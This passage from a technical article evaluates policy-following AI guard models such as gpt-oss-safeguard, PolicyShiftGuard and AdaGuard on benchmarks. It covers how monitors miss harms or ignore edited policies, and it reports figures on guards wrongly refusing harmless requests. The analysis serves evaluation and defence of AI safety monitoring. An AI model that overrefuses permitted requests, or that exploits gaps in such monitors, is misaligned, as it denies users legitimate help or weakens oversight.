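| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% understates the model's accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and mistakes on them were independent, it would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or how the errors split between false positives and missed harms, so the figure is useful for comparing models but not for predicting what users will experience.

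The extra training added 12 to 14 points over the ordinary gpt-oss models on this first test, but only 2.5 to 4.2 on the public sets. The 20B model matched the 120B model on one public set and scored slightly higher on the other, so an operator with a single policy may have no reason to pay for the larger model.

### What a public score measures

As in the Granite Guardian tests, a guard loses points on a public dataset wherever its policy differs from the labellers' rules, even if it follows that policy correctly.

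ToxicChat's test set has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. Suppose a guard applies its policy perfectly, but the policy permits 10% of the prompts labelled toxic and forbids 1% of those labelled harmless. The guard would catch 320 of the 356 toxic prompts and flag 47 harmless ones, for an F1 of 88.5%. The 11.5-point shortfall would come entirely from differences between the guard's policy and the labellers' rules.

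OpenAI had an advantage on the 2022 set, where it used its internal safety policies and adapted one to allow for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies. The lower scores on ToxicChat may partly reflect a poorer match between that prompt and the labellers' rules.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, limited this kind of fitting by giving both gpt-oss-safeguard models the same broad policy. The policy was written to OpenAI's template and used unchanged on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardMix's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. This makes the test fairer but guarantees some mismatch between the policy and the datasets' labels. For example, the policy lists a request for a steamy romance scene between adults as safe, so a guard that followed it would lose points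 on any dataset whose labellers counted such requests as toxic.

In Mozilla.ai's own tests, reported on its documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the guard had an F1 of 82.5% on OpenAI's moderation set, close to OpenAI's figure, and 91.6% on WildGuardMix. It also flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 44% of those in OR-Bench. The harmless prompts in both sets resemble harmful ones, so these rates probably overstate false refusals on ordinary traffic. The page doesn't include the policy Mozilla.ai used, so the 44% could come from the model or from a policy with too few exemptions.

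### Rules that interact

*SafePyramid*, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, gives the guard a conversation and a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and the guard has to name exactly the rules that the conversation violates. At the first level, the rules are independent. The second level adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can tighten one. The third rewrites everything in invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. The table gives the share of policies for which the model named exactly the right set of rules.

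| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The 120B model failed almost completely once rules depended on one another, but it recovered most of the loss when it judged one rule per call. It could evidently apply one exception but had trouble tracking many at once. Part of the recovery came from the test, which had already picked out the policy text relevant to each rule. An operator would have to do that work and, at the second level, pay for about 29 calls per conversation instead of one.

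These figures overstate the problem for an operator who only needs to know whether to block. The conversations break about six rules each on average, and a guard that names five of the six still blocks correctly. Because the conversations break so many rules, the test also reveals little about false refusals of harmless ones. The lesson for the pharmacy is to write each exemption next to the rule it limits, and to split a long policy before adding a twentieth rule.

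### When a trained classifier does better

OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, labelled examples are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than speed. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. By that account, a pharmacy that has 300 labelled messages and sees new slang every month should write a policy, while a large platform with years of labelled spam should train a classifier.

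The other drawback is the compute and time that reasoning takes. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning. Na timed another reasoning guard, which judges images and text. The guard took around 10 seconds and wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, while a guard that gives only a label took 68 milliseconds. Most of the extra time goes on writing out the reasoning, not on reading a policy. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model from Chakrabarti and colleagues, reads an operator's policy and returns a label in under 200 milliseconds. They report that it is at least as accurate as frontier models across seven kinds of harm, so an operator who wants an editable policy doesn't necessarily need a guard that reasons.

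OpenAI reduces the delay in two ways. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and only that goes to Safety Reasoner. With Na's timings, a fast filter that forwards 5% of traffic would cut the average from 10 seconds to about 0.57 seconds. As with the two stages in Claude Code, anything the first filter misses never reaches the second stage. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with the answer and intervenes if it finds a problem. Users then don't wait for the check, but some may see part of a harmful answer before OpenAI intervenes.

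### Adjusting a guard that gives no score

The weights are open, so an operator could set a threshold on the probability of the digit 1, but once the model has reasoned, that probability is probably as poor a guide as Granite Guardian's. Asking the model to state its confidence does not solve the problem. Chegini and colleagues found that when QwQ-32B reasoned first, its average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 16.8% using token probabilities and 15.5% using stated confidence. With stated confidence, recall was zero on four of the nine datasets. The "confidence" field in OpenAI's longest output format therefore deserves little trust until the operator has tested it.

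**Severity levels in the policy.** The operator can define several severity tiers and decide afterwards which ones to block, much as FlexGuard's users choose a cut-off. OpenAI's sample spam policy has four tiers, numbered 0, 2, 3 and 4. The software allows tier 0 and blocks the rest, and it also escalates tier 4, which covers phishing and malware. A more lenient operator could allow tier 2, which covers unsolicited advertising. Multiple tiers still need only one call per item, but they make the policy longer because every boundary needs its own wording and examples. OpenAI gives no error rates for the tiers.

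The sample also shows how easily such a scale goes wrong. It labels tier 2 "medium confidence" and tier 4 "maximum severity", so a higher tier can mean either more confidence or more severe content. The model is supposed to go down one tier when a case is unclear, but there is no tier 1 below tier 2. An unclear advertisement therefore has no defined label, and the operator's software may block it or let it through, depending on how it was written.

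**A rule for doubtful cases.** The pharmacy could add a third label, 2, for messages where it isn't clear who will take the medicine, and send those to a pharmacist. This would take up the pharmacist's time, and the model may use the label too often or hardly ever, which the pharmacy can find out only by counting. It would take less work to state in the policy how sure the model must be. The instruction to answer "unsafe" only at 90% certainty, which helped QwQ-32B on ToxicChat, also raised the recall of K2-Think, another reasoning model, from 35.9% to 55.0% at a 1% false-positive rate. Nobody has shown that the stated percentage matches a real probability, so an operator should try different percentages and measure the result at each one.

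**Reasoning effort.** The operator can set effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI's report compares the three settings only on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, where the 120B model's average rose from 78.1% to 80.9%. This test doesn't directly measure classification. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) found no clear gain from medium or high effort when the ordinary gpt-oss 120B model decided whether records referred to the same merchant. Across the models tested, more effort multiplied the typical waiting time by 1.8 to 5. On *SafePyramid*, the highest effort hardly helped GPT-5.5 with independent rules, but it raised the model's score, which included near-matches, by 5.5 points with exceptions and by 14.5 with invented terms. High effort is therefore worth trying on a policy full of exceptions and probably wasted on a simple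 one. It can't replace a threshold, because the operator can't know in advance whether it will reduce false refusals or missed harms.

As with Granite Guardian in reasoning mode, the operator can run the model several times on the same message, use the number of runs that find a violation as a rough score, and choose how many are enough to block. The table shows the chance of a block with five independent runs for each of three invented messages.

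| Runs needed to block | Harmful, flagged in 60% of runs | Harmless, flagged in 20% of runs | Harmless, flagged in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 99% | 67% | Almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 68% | 6% | 99% |
| All 5 | 8% | 0.03% | 59% |

Of the four methods, this is the closest to a real threshold. It takes five times the compute, but waiting time need not rise if the runs happen in parallel. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measured the benefit for a GPT-4o-based guard used in online organisations that vote on shared funds. The guard looks for proposals whose code does not match their description. Going from one run to three raised recall from 93.2% to 97.7%, and five or seven runs raised it no further. In the test of 144 proposals, that meant catching two more malicious ones. The published false positive rate stayed at around 15 in 100 harmless proposals.

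The last column of the table suggests why. Voting evens out chance variation between runs but keeps any mistake that the model makes consistently. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves this for majority votes. In its mathematics example, each of two models gave the right answer at least once in nine attempts on 6.6% of problems, but a more common wrong answer won the vote. Reasoning seems to make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found in all ten comparisons that two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. When the only possible verdicts are 0 and 1, two wrong verdicts always match. Five identical votes against the patient whose morphine prescription ran out would show only that the model interprets "valid"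 the same way every time.

A split vote is more informative because it marks an item as doubtful, so the operator has a reason to send it to a person. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses a similar disagreement signal for hate speech and sets the cut-off on 200 calibration items, based on how well it identifies the ones that human annotators also disagreed about. An operator could repeat the run only for messages that the first run flagged. This uses less compute and can clear some false refusals, but it can't recover harms that the first run missed.

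## Tests in which the policy changes and the content stays the same

When an operator rewrites a policy, the guard model may keep applying the idea of harm it learned in training instead of the new text. An ordinary test often won't reveal this, because most of what a policy forbids is content that the guard would flag anyway.

A flip-pair test shows the guard the same item twice, under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. Take the question "How much morphine would kill an adult?" An online pharmacy's policy might exempt questions about doses, so the guard should pass it. A policy for a children's homework helper might forbid questions about lethal doses, so the guard should flag it. If the guard gives the same verdict both times, one of them is wrong and it gets no credit for the pair.

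### How ignoring the policy can go unnoticed

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. For 800 of them, such as requests for ransomware or a cake recipe, the correct verdict is the same under any sensible policy. The other 200 are 100 messages, each shown under two policies that require opposite verdicts. Suppose also that a guard ignores the policy and gets 90% of the 800 right. It gives the same verdict twice on each pair, so exactly one of the two is right. Its accuracy is (720 + 100) / 1,000, or 82%, and its pair score is zero.

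F1 can hide the fault even when the test contains only pairs. Half the items are harmful, so a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7%. A guard that decided each verdict by coin toss would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, so a pair score far below 25% suggests that the verdict depends on the content alone.

Pairs also need controls, which are items whose correct verdict stays the same when the policy changes. Without them, a guard that flags more of everything whenever a policy sounds strict could score well.

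### The same image under different policies

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues ran a flip-pair test on image guards in July 2026. Their benchmark combines seven risk categories, such as nudity and regulated goods, with settings such as medical education and strict family protection, to make 28 policies. For example, the medical policy allows nudity in an educational context, while the family policy blocks it everywhere.

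Each of the 2,000 items consists of one of 265 images and seven policies, one per risk category. The image is a violation if any of the seven policies prohibits it. Half the items use 16 policies from the families on which Song and colleagues trained their guard, PolicyShiftGuard, and the other half use 12 policies held out of its training. To calculate the pair score, Song and colleagues group items by image and risk category, find the share of opposite-label pairs in each group for which the guard labels both items correctly, and average the shares across groups.

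The table gives results in percent. The first row is calculated for a test that is half harmful.

| Guard | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Pair score, 16 training-family policies | Pair score, 12 held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
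| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 73.8 | 66.7 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The published scores suggest that half the items are harmful. If so, accuracy and F1 together show how often a model misses violations and how often it flags permitted items. On the first 16 policies, GuardReasoner-VL flagged about 84% of violations and 79% of permitted items, while Llama Guard 4 flagged about 20% and 16%. GuardReasoner-VL blocked most items and Llama Guard 4 passed most, but the policy made little difference to either. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an earlier image test with five policies, reports a more extreme case in which Llama Guard scored 100 under one policy and 0 under three others.

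By the same calculation, PolicyShiftGuard 7B caught about 90% of violations of the training-family policies but only 61% of violations of the held-out ones. Its false-positive rate rose much less, from about 17% to 21%, so unfamiliar policies mainly increased misses. Gemini 3 Flash also caught about 62% of violations of the held-out policies, with a false-positive rate of 6%. It was more accurate on those policies than PolicyShiftGuard (78.3% against 69.9%) despite its lower pair score. Accuracy and pair score can disagree because the pair score leaves out items without a matching partner and gives every group equal weight. On these figures, an operator worried about false refusals might well choose Gemini.

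### Training on pairs

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. In the first, they shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model couldn't rely on a rule's position. In the second, they trained it on flip pairs, with an extra penalty for each pair:

penalty = max(0, m − (risk score under the blocking policy − risk score under the permitting policy))

The target gap between the two scores is m. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. Ordinary training corrects each verdict separately, while this penalty compares the two.

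The second stage lowered the 7B model's average F1 from 72.9 to 59.2 without the penalty, but raised it to 76.9 with the penalty. The second stage raised the model's pair score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4, but lowered the score on the other policies from 83.1 to 73.8.

A version that reasoned before answering reached only 46.8 on the held-out pairs. Reasoning did help Qwen3.5 35B, a general-purpose model without this training. It raised the model's average pair score from 18.6 to 29.8, but also its time per image from about 0.1 to 13 seconds.

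To label the test, three multimodal models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote settled disagreements, and fixed rules turned the facts into a verdict under each policy. People who took the test without seeing the labels agreed with 88% of them on the first half and 90% on the second. If one label in ten were wrong at random, even a perfect guard would match both labels in only 81% of pairs. PolicyShiftGuard 3B scored 79.0, close to that limit, perhaps partly because it was trained on labels made the same way.

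These results may not carry over to text. An image guard can fail a pair because it misses a small licence plate, even if it interprets the policy correctly. Text guards don't have that problem, but they must handle slang, false stories and long conversations, which this benchmark doesn't cover.

### Changing the rules for text guards

The studies of text guards also change policies, but they score each verdict separately instead of in pairs. *LPG* also applied its deletion test, described earlier, to DynaGuard 8B. With the broken rule deleted, the conversation no longer broke any rule, but DynaGuard classified it as safe only 36% of the time, compared with 64% for the small general-purpose model without reasoning.

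DynaGuard was still the most accurate of the four models in a related test, at 81.7%. Putting the same rules in a different order lowered its average accuracy to 74.2%. The deletion test probably overstates the general-purpose model's accuracy, because a guard that rarely flags anything will call most conversations safe both before and after the deletion. It would not have earned credit for that under a flip-pair score.

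Some developers try to prevent the fault in training. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory hate-speech policies, such as one that bans microaggressions and another that bans only violent threats against a few groups. A model can't apply both correctly by relying on one general idea of hate speech.

Alibaba used a similar method for YuFeng-XGuard. For each training text, another model wrote new rules, some that reversed the original verdict and some that left it unchanged. At runtime, an operator can add a risk category, or widen or narrow an existing one. One sample policy narrows "Medicine" to texts that encourage readers to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels, which is close to what the online pharmacy needs.

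Alibaba wrote two tests of this feature, and *YuFeng-XGuard* gives recall and precision for both.

| Model | Added rules: recall | Precision | Widened or narrowed categories: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |

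Almost all the mistakes with added rules were misses, but with changed categories, most of the mistakes by three of the four models were false positives. If half the items in the changed-category test were violations, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 88% of the permitted items and YuFeng-XGuard about 48%. One likely reason is that the models kept flagging content that the narrowed category no longer covered. An operator who narrows a definition to reduce false refusals should therefore test the newly permitted content first.

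### AdaGuard and naming the broken rule

AdaGuard, which Feng and colleagues released in September 2026, judges records of what an AI agent did, including its tool calls and their results. For their dataset, AdaptiveSafety, the researchers altered records and policies in three ways:

- They changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy and kept the record the same.
- They kept the policy and changed a fact in the record, such as whether the user had authorised the action.
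- They reordered or renumbered the rules, or added rules that the agent had not broken, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

The test set has 1,000 items, half of them violations, and the policies have between 1 and 100 rules. The guard must list every rule the agent broke, or report that there were no violations. This partly substitutes for scoring pairs, because a guard that reacts only to suspicious content can't identify which rule was broken. Feng and colleagues kept related variants in the same split, so they could also have scored pairs, but they report results only for single items.

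They also ran the guards on DynaBench, a test set from *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) that covers rules businesses write for their chatbots, such as a ban on offering refunds. People wrote short descriptions, which language models expanded into the 543 test conversations. None of the test rules appear in DynaGuard's training data.

The table shows recall and the false-positive rate on both tests, with the false-positive rate calculated from the published precision, recall and class sizes. Jev is a commercial model from Typesafe AI that returns a probability for each rule, and the researchers counted a rule as broken at 0.5 or above.

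| Guard | AdaptiveSafety: recall | False positives | DynaBench: recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 8B | 82% | 3% | 75% | 21% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 73% | 45% | 69% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 29% | 14% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 42% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 21% | 81% | 20% |
| Jev | 88% | 23% | 72% | 5% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each have far fewer false positives on their own developers' test. An operator's policies won't exactly match either test, so it is safer to plan with the higher false-positive figure for each guard. GPT-5.2 caught more violations than AdaGuard on AdaptiveSafety, but it flagged 42% of the compliant records.

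AdaGuard 8B gave exactly the right answer on 77.1% of AdaptiveSafety items, but that figure overstates how well it identifies broken rules because it includes 484 compliant records, where the right answer was that the agent broke none. Of the 500 violating records, AdaGuard named exactly the right rules in 287, or 57%, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Jev. In a quarter of the violating records, AdaGuard detected a violation but listed the wrong set of rules. A system that only needs to block violations can tolerate this error, but an agent that receives the named rule as feedback may correct the wrong behavior.

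The labels of both tests deserve some caution. Feng and colleagues report no check of AdaptiveSafety's labels by people. Hoover and colleagues had three people check 743 of DynaGuard's training examples and found strong agreement with the labels (a kappa of 0.85), but that check did not include the 543 test conversations.

### Guards that do not fit the test

Some of the low scores in that table reflect a poor fit between guard and test. Qwen3Guard uses the policy only as background and classifies content by its own fixed categories. It caught only 6 of DynaBench's 267 violations, even though Feng and colleagues counted both its "unsafe" and "controversial" verdicts as violations. It has no category for an unauthorised refund, so its score doesn't measure how well it detects weapons or self-harm.

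Forcing such a guard to use the operator's rules only partly solves the problem. When Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a new category, "Policy Violations", covering anything that broke a rule in the policy, its F1 was just 13.1%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used a different method for Shieldstral, a guard that answers questions about a policy. It ran the guard ten times on each social media post, once for every harm label, and treated the post as safe only if all ten scores were below 0.5, so a false positive on any one label was enough to flag a harmless post.

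Answers in the wrong format can also count as errors. On AdaptiveSafety, 139 of YuFeng-XGuard's answers and 103 of Gemini's were invalid. If all of them had been valid and correct, YuFeng-XGuard's accuracy would have been 71.2% instead of 57.3%, and Gemini's would have been 82.4% instead of 72.1%. An operator would face the same failures in production, but a better prompt or parser might prevent many of them. Laya's software cuts off long inputs, so the model received only part of each AdaptiveSafety item.

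Public labels may not fit the policy either, as in the tests of gpt-oss-safeguard. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that addressed this problem in several public benchmarks by reversing labels that contradicted the policy in use.

### Choosing a policy and applying it

All these tests give the guard the right policy. A company with dozens of policies may also need a system that chooses the relevant one, and a wrong choice can produce a wrong verdict even if the guard applies the chosen policy correctly.

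In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B guard to read the record of an agent's actions and a short description of each policy in a library, open up to five policies, and then judge the record. A choice counts as correct if the right policy is among those opened. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct choices from 94.4% to 98.5%, but the average number of policies opened also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2, so part of the gain may come from opening more policies. The guard opened decoy policies less than 1% of the time.

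When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library from 10 policies to 50, the share of correct policy choices fell from 99.4% to 97.1%, but the average F1 on six agent-safety benchmarks rose from 86.1 to 87.9. The extra policies may have given the guard useful rules that were missing from the one policy counted as correct.

RePolicy's average F1 of 88.15 was the highest of the 20 systems tested. But the benchmarks contain mostly harmful records, and one contains no safe records, so flagging everything would score 79.8, more than any of the nine other specialised guards did. Jiang and colleagues report only F1, which limits what we can infer about false positives. On ATBench, where half the records are harmful, an F1 of 99.4 means that RePolicy made at most six mistakes in 1,000 records. On OpenAgentSafety, an F1 of 62.8 means that it missed between 30% and 54% of the harmful records.

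Other researchers wrote and labelled the six benchmarks, so RePolicy didn't have the advantage of being tested on its own benchmark. But they didn't use RePolicy's library to decide what was harmful, so some of its apparent mistakes may be differences of policy. A language model produced RePolicy's training records.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, October 2026) provides a cleaner way to separate the two kinds of error. It arranges 73 policies as the leaves of a tree covering content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. A small classifier chooses one branch at a time until it reaches a policy, then judges the item under that policy. It found the right policy for 93.1% of 1,000 records, and choosing from a flat list of all 73 worked about as well, at 92.4%. Both methods were helped by the software calling the guard, which specifies the kind of audit and, for compliance, which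 law or company policy applies.

The researchers then ran the guard on 86 items with safety labels, first letting it choose the policy and then supplying the correct one. It judged 57 items correctly when it chose the policy and 58 when it was given the correct one, so supplying the correct policy reduced its mistakes only from 29 to 28. In the compliance branch, the guard chose the right policy for all 41 items but judged only 18 of them correctly.

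Most of these mistakes were missed harms. When the guard chose the policy itself, it missed 28 of 50 unsafe items and flagged one of 36 safe ones. When Hu and colleagues put all 73 policies in one long prompt, the guard missed 11 unsafe items and flagged seven safe ones, but took 3.5 times as long. They also report a safety accuracy of 93.7% on 7,033 other records, so a good overall score may be a poor guide to performance under a particular policy.

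In a small test with controls from the same study, Hu and colleagues edited rules on matters such as who may receive a file and how long a company may keep data. The edits reversed the correct verdict for 30 actions but not for 30 controls. Jev-Guard gives two verdicts on each action, "compliant" or "violation" from one output and "safe" or "unsafe" from the other.

| Output | Right before and after the edit | Controls right |
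|---|---|---|
| "Compliant" or "violation" | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| "Safe" or "unsafe" | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

When the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the first output still called all six newly prohibited actions compliant. The second output correctly changed its verdict on those six, but it also called six permitted 14-day cases unsafe. It would have looked perfect if the test had included only pairs in which the correct verdict changed. The correct answers came from fixed conditions rather than independent annotators, and six affected actions per rule are too few for the exact rates to mean much.

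Changing the list of categories caused other errors. When the researchers split a category in two, the guard failed on all four actions that required the new distinction. Reversing the order of the categories lowered accuracy from 96% to 75%.

Even when a guard follows an edited policy, the system may not act on it. In Jev-Guard, a separate permission check decides whether an action goes ahead, and it doesn't read the policy that the guard chose from the tree. Tightening a rule in the tree therefore changes the guard's diagnosis, but not which actions the system blocks.

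## IBM's policy files: from a company rule to a tested definition

All these tests start from a finished policy. In most companies, the rule begins as a sentence in a compliance manual, and someone has to rewrite it as text that a guard model can apply. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* describes open-source tools that IBM released for this job in August 2026.

IBM's researchers found ready-made guards too vague. Their underlying principles are hard to verify and sometimes cause false refusals, and the operator can't change them. The right answer can also depend on the country. A travel assistant may recommend a brewery where adults can legally drink, but not where alcohol is banned. Writing a policy in free prose doesn't necessarily help, because people interpret it differently and discussions about it easily stay too abstract to produce enforceable rules.

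General risk categories miss most violations in finance. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four guards on 10,400 requests from exercises in which people tried to make Bloomberg's financial assistants misbehave. Using their standard categories, the guards caught between 7% and 22% of the violations. Almost all of the guards failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock-market fund.

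### What goes into a policy file

In an invented example, a bank allows its assistant to explain investments but not to give personal investment advice. The table shows how the bank might fill in IBM's format.

| Field | Purpose | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The requests this risk covers | A customer asks what to do with their own money |
| Reply cannot contain | Forbidden content | A recommendation to buy, sell or hold an investment; a choice of product for this customer |
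| Reply may contain | Permitted content | How an investment works; its fees and risks; an offer to book an adviser |
| Reply type | How the assistant should respond | Partial response |
| Exception code | A name for the violation | PERSONAL_ADVICE_EXCEPTION |
| Version | For keeping track of changes | v1.0 |

The seven standard reply types are to refuse, inform, inform with a disclaimer, change the subject politely, answer only the safe part, pass the customer to a person, or reply normally and log the exchange for review. The exception code works like an error code in ordinary software, so the application can log it or pass it to another agent to handle.

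IBM wants versions so that auditors can see how a policy has changed, but its field list defines the version field as the version of the file format. The bank should therefore also track the version of the rule itself, as IBM did by keeping each version in its own folder.

### Nine people try the format

IBM tested the format with two groups of intended users. The first group started with draft policies for 102 risks, which the researchers had compiled from public benchmarks and risk frameworks. Five participants, including lawyers, security specialists and AI scientists, could correct, merge or delete these drafts. A sixth, who had real authority in the organisation, then approved or rejected each policy as if it were about to go into use.

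The 102 policies became 80, partly because many overlapped. The approver also rejected some because the risk didn't need mitigating in the given scenario. The lawyers were more cautious about vocabulary and often brought documents to support a change. They preferred meetings and chat messages to git, the version-control system the technical participants used.

In the second trial, three other legal experts wrote a policy from scratch. One drafted it, and the others revised it in Word so they could track their changes. Both groups largely ignored the version, reply type and exception code, and the researchers suggest developers can add these later. For the bank, the reply type seems too important to leave to developers, because it determines whether a customer who asks for advice gets an explanation or a flat refusal.

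The nine participants found the format intuitive, but that is a small sample, and the trial didn't compare it with an ordinary written policy. It also didn't test whether two people would apply a finished policy to the same requests in the same way, which matters more for a guard model.

Because of the overlaps, IBM wrote a script that looks for policies on similar topics and reports any that permit what another forbids. The bank might find, for example, that its marketing policy lets the assistant suggest products while another policy forbids it. An expert still has to check the script's findings.

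### A separate definition for requests

IBM's policy format specifies what a reply may contain. IBM provides a tool that converts policy files into criteria for Granite Guardian, but the bank would have to rewrite those criteria to check customers' requests, because a customer's question doesn't contain a recommendation.

The bank should also decide what happens after a flag. If it blocks "Should I move my savings into bonds?", the customer doesn't get the explanation of bonds that the policy permits. The bank could instead use the flag to give the assistant stricter instructions, and have a second guard check the reply for recommendations. A false positive would then do the customer much less harm.

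The bank's first definition is short:

> The user message asks for investment advice or guidance.

This is too broad, because "What should I know before buying a bond?" asks for guidance too. The bank could borrow a more precise text from Gehrmann and colleagues, whose category of financial advice covers whether to buy, sell or hold, rankings of investments, price predictions and the timing of trades. But that category forbids a price forecast for anybody, while the bank's rule concerns advice to a particular customer. The second definition therefore sets its own boundary:

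> The user message asks what the customer, or someone the customer names, should do with their own money: whether to buy, sell or hold an investment, how much to invest, when, or which product to choose. A request framed as a story or a hypothetical still counts. This definition excludes questions about how an investment works or about its fees, risks or tax; requests for published facts; comparisons that do not ask which product to choose; requests for help with an order the customer has already decided on; and requests to speak to an adviser.

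### Building the test set

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) observes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests somebody built. Calling one risk definition better than another also depends on the test, so the bank needs one that can expose both false refusals and missed harms. The bank's test set has four parts.

| Part | Example | Correct label |
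|---|---|---|
| 200 clear violations | "I'm 58 and have £40,000 saved. Should I put it in shares?" | Violation |
| 200 harmless near-misses | "Why do people often move from shares to bonds as they get older?" | Permitted |
| 1,000 ordinary requests | "Where can I find my fund's annual statement?" | Permitted |
| 150 paraphrases | "58, 40k in the bank, all in on stocks, yes or no" | Same as the original |

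The ordinary requests are a random sample from the assistant's log, minus the few that break the rule. The bank creates the paraphrases by rewriting 50 of the other items in three ways each, with slang, typing errors or a cover story. It reports the paraphrase results separately because four versions of one question provide less evidence than four different questions.

A compliance officer and an investment adviser label the items independently, without seeing the guard's verdicts. They agree on 368 of the 400 candidates for the first two parts, or 92%. Each calls about half the items violations, so they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

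The 32 disagreements show where the rule is unclear. One concerns the question "Is 80% in shares too much at 58?" The compliance officer considers it personal because the person asking is probably 58, while the adviser considers it general. To settle it, they add a sentence to the definition: "A question about people of a certain age counts only if the customer says it is about them or someone they name." They then relabel every item the sentence affects and replace a few to restore the balance of 200 and 200. A third person's vote would have settled the label without clarifying the rule given to the guard.

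Gehrmann and colleagues combined the two methods. At least three trained annotators labelled each item, and the team used the majority label and refined the guidelines as the work went on.

Choi and colleagues instead had three language models label each item for ExpGuard, the guard for finance, medicine and law. They kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category of harm. This removed 4.8% of the generated items in the three professions. The filter is reasonable for training data, but in a test it removes some of the borderline cases on which two definitions are most likely to differ.

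Several of the researchers, who had worked in banking, then checked the labels of the 964 finance items. Their agreement with the models, measured by kappa, was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. Some of that agreement may come from their having seen the models' labels before judging the items. No experts checked the medical and legal labels. Some labels are debatable. For example, one item marked harmful asks how to bet on both sides of an event at different bookmakers for a guaranteed profit, though the researchers themselves explain that this isn't always illegal.

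### Comparing the two definitions

The bank runs both definitions at a threshold of 0.50 on this first test set. It then sets a new threshold for the second definition and runs both on a final test set of the same size. All the figures are invented.

| | Violations caught (of 200) | Near-misses flagged (of 200) | Ordinary requests flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test: broad definition | 190 | 120 | 10 |
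| First test: narrow definition | 180 | 24 | 4 |
| Final test: broad definition | 189 | 118 | 11 |
| Final test: narrow definition, new threshold | 187 | 38 | 6 |

In the first test, the narrow definition reduces the false-positive rate from 60% to 12% on near-misses and from 1% to 0.4% on ordinary requests. Recall falls from 95% to 90%. The near-misses show what the new wording fixed, but only the ordinary requests indicate how many customers the guard will refuse. Pooling the two sets would give false-positive rates of 10.8% before the change and 2.3% after, but both figures depend on how many near-misses the bank wrote.

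On 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them violations, the narrow definition would miss 50 more violations than the broad one and refuse 594 fewer harmless requests, or about 12 fewer false refusals for each extra miss. If a missed violation is as bad as 30 false refusals, the broad definition is the better choice at these thresholds.

With 180 of 200 violations caught, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 85% to 94% if all 200 are separate questions. If the bank had written 50 questions in four wordings each, and the guard had treated all four wordings alike, the result would be equivalent to 45 catches out of 50, and the interval would widen to between 78% and 97%.

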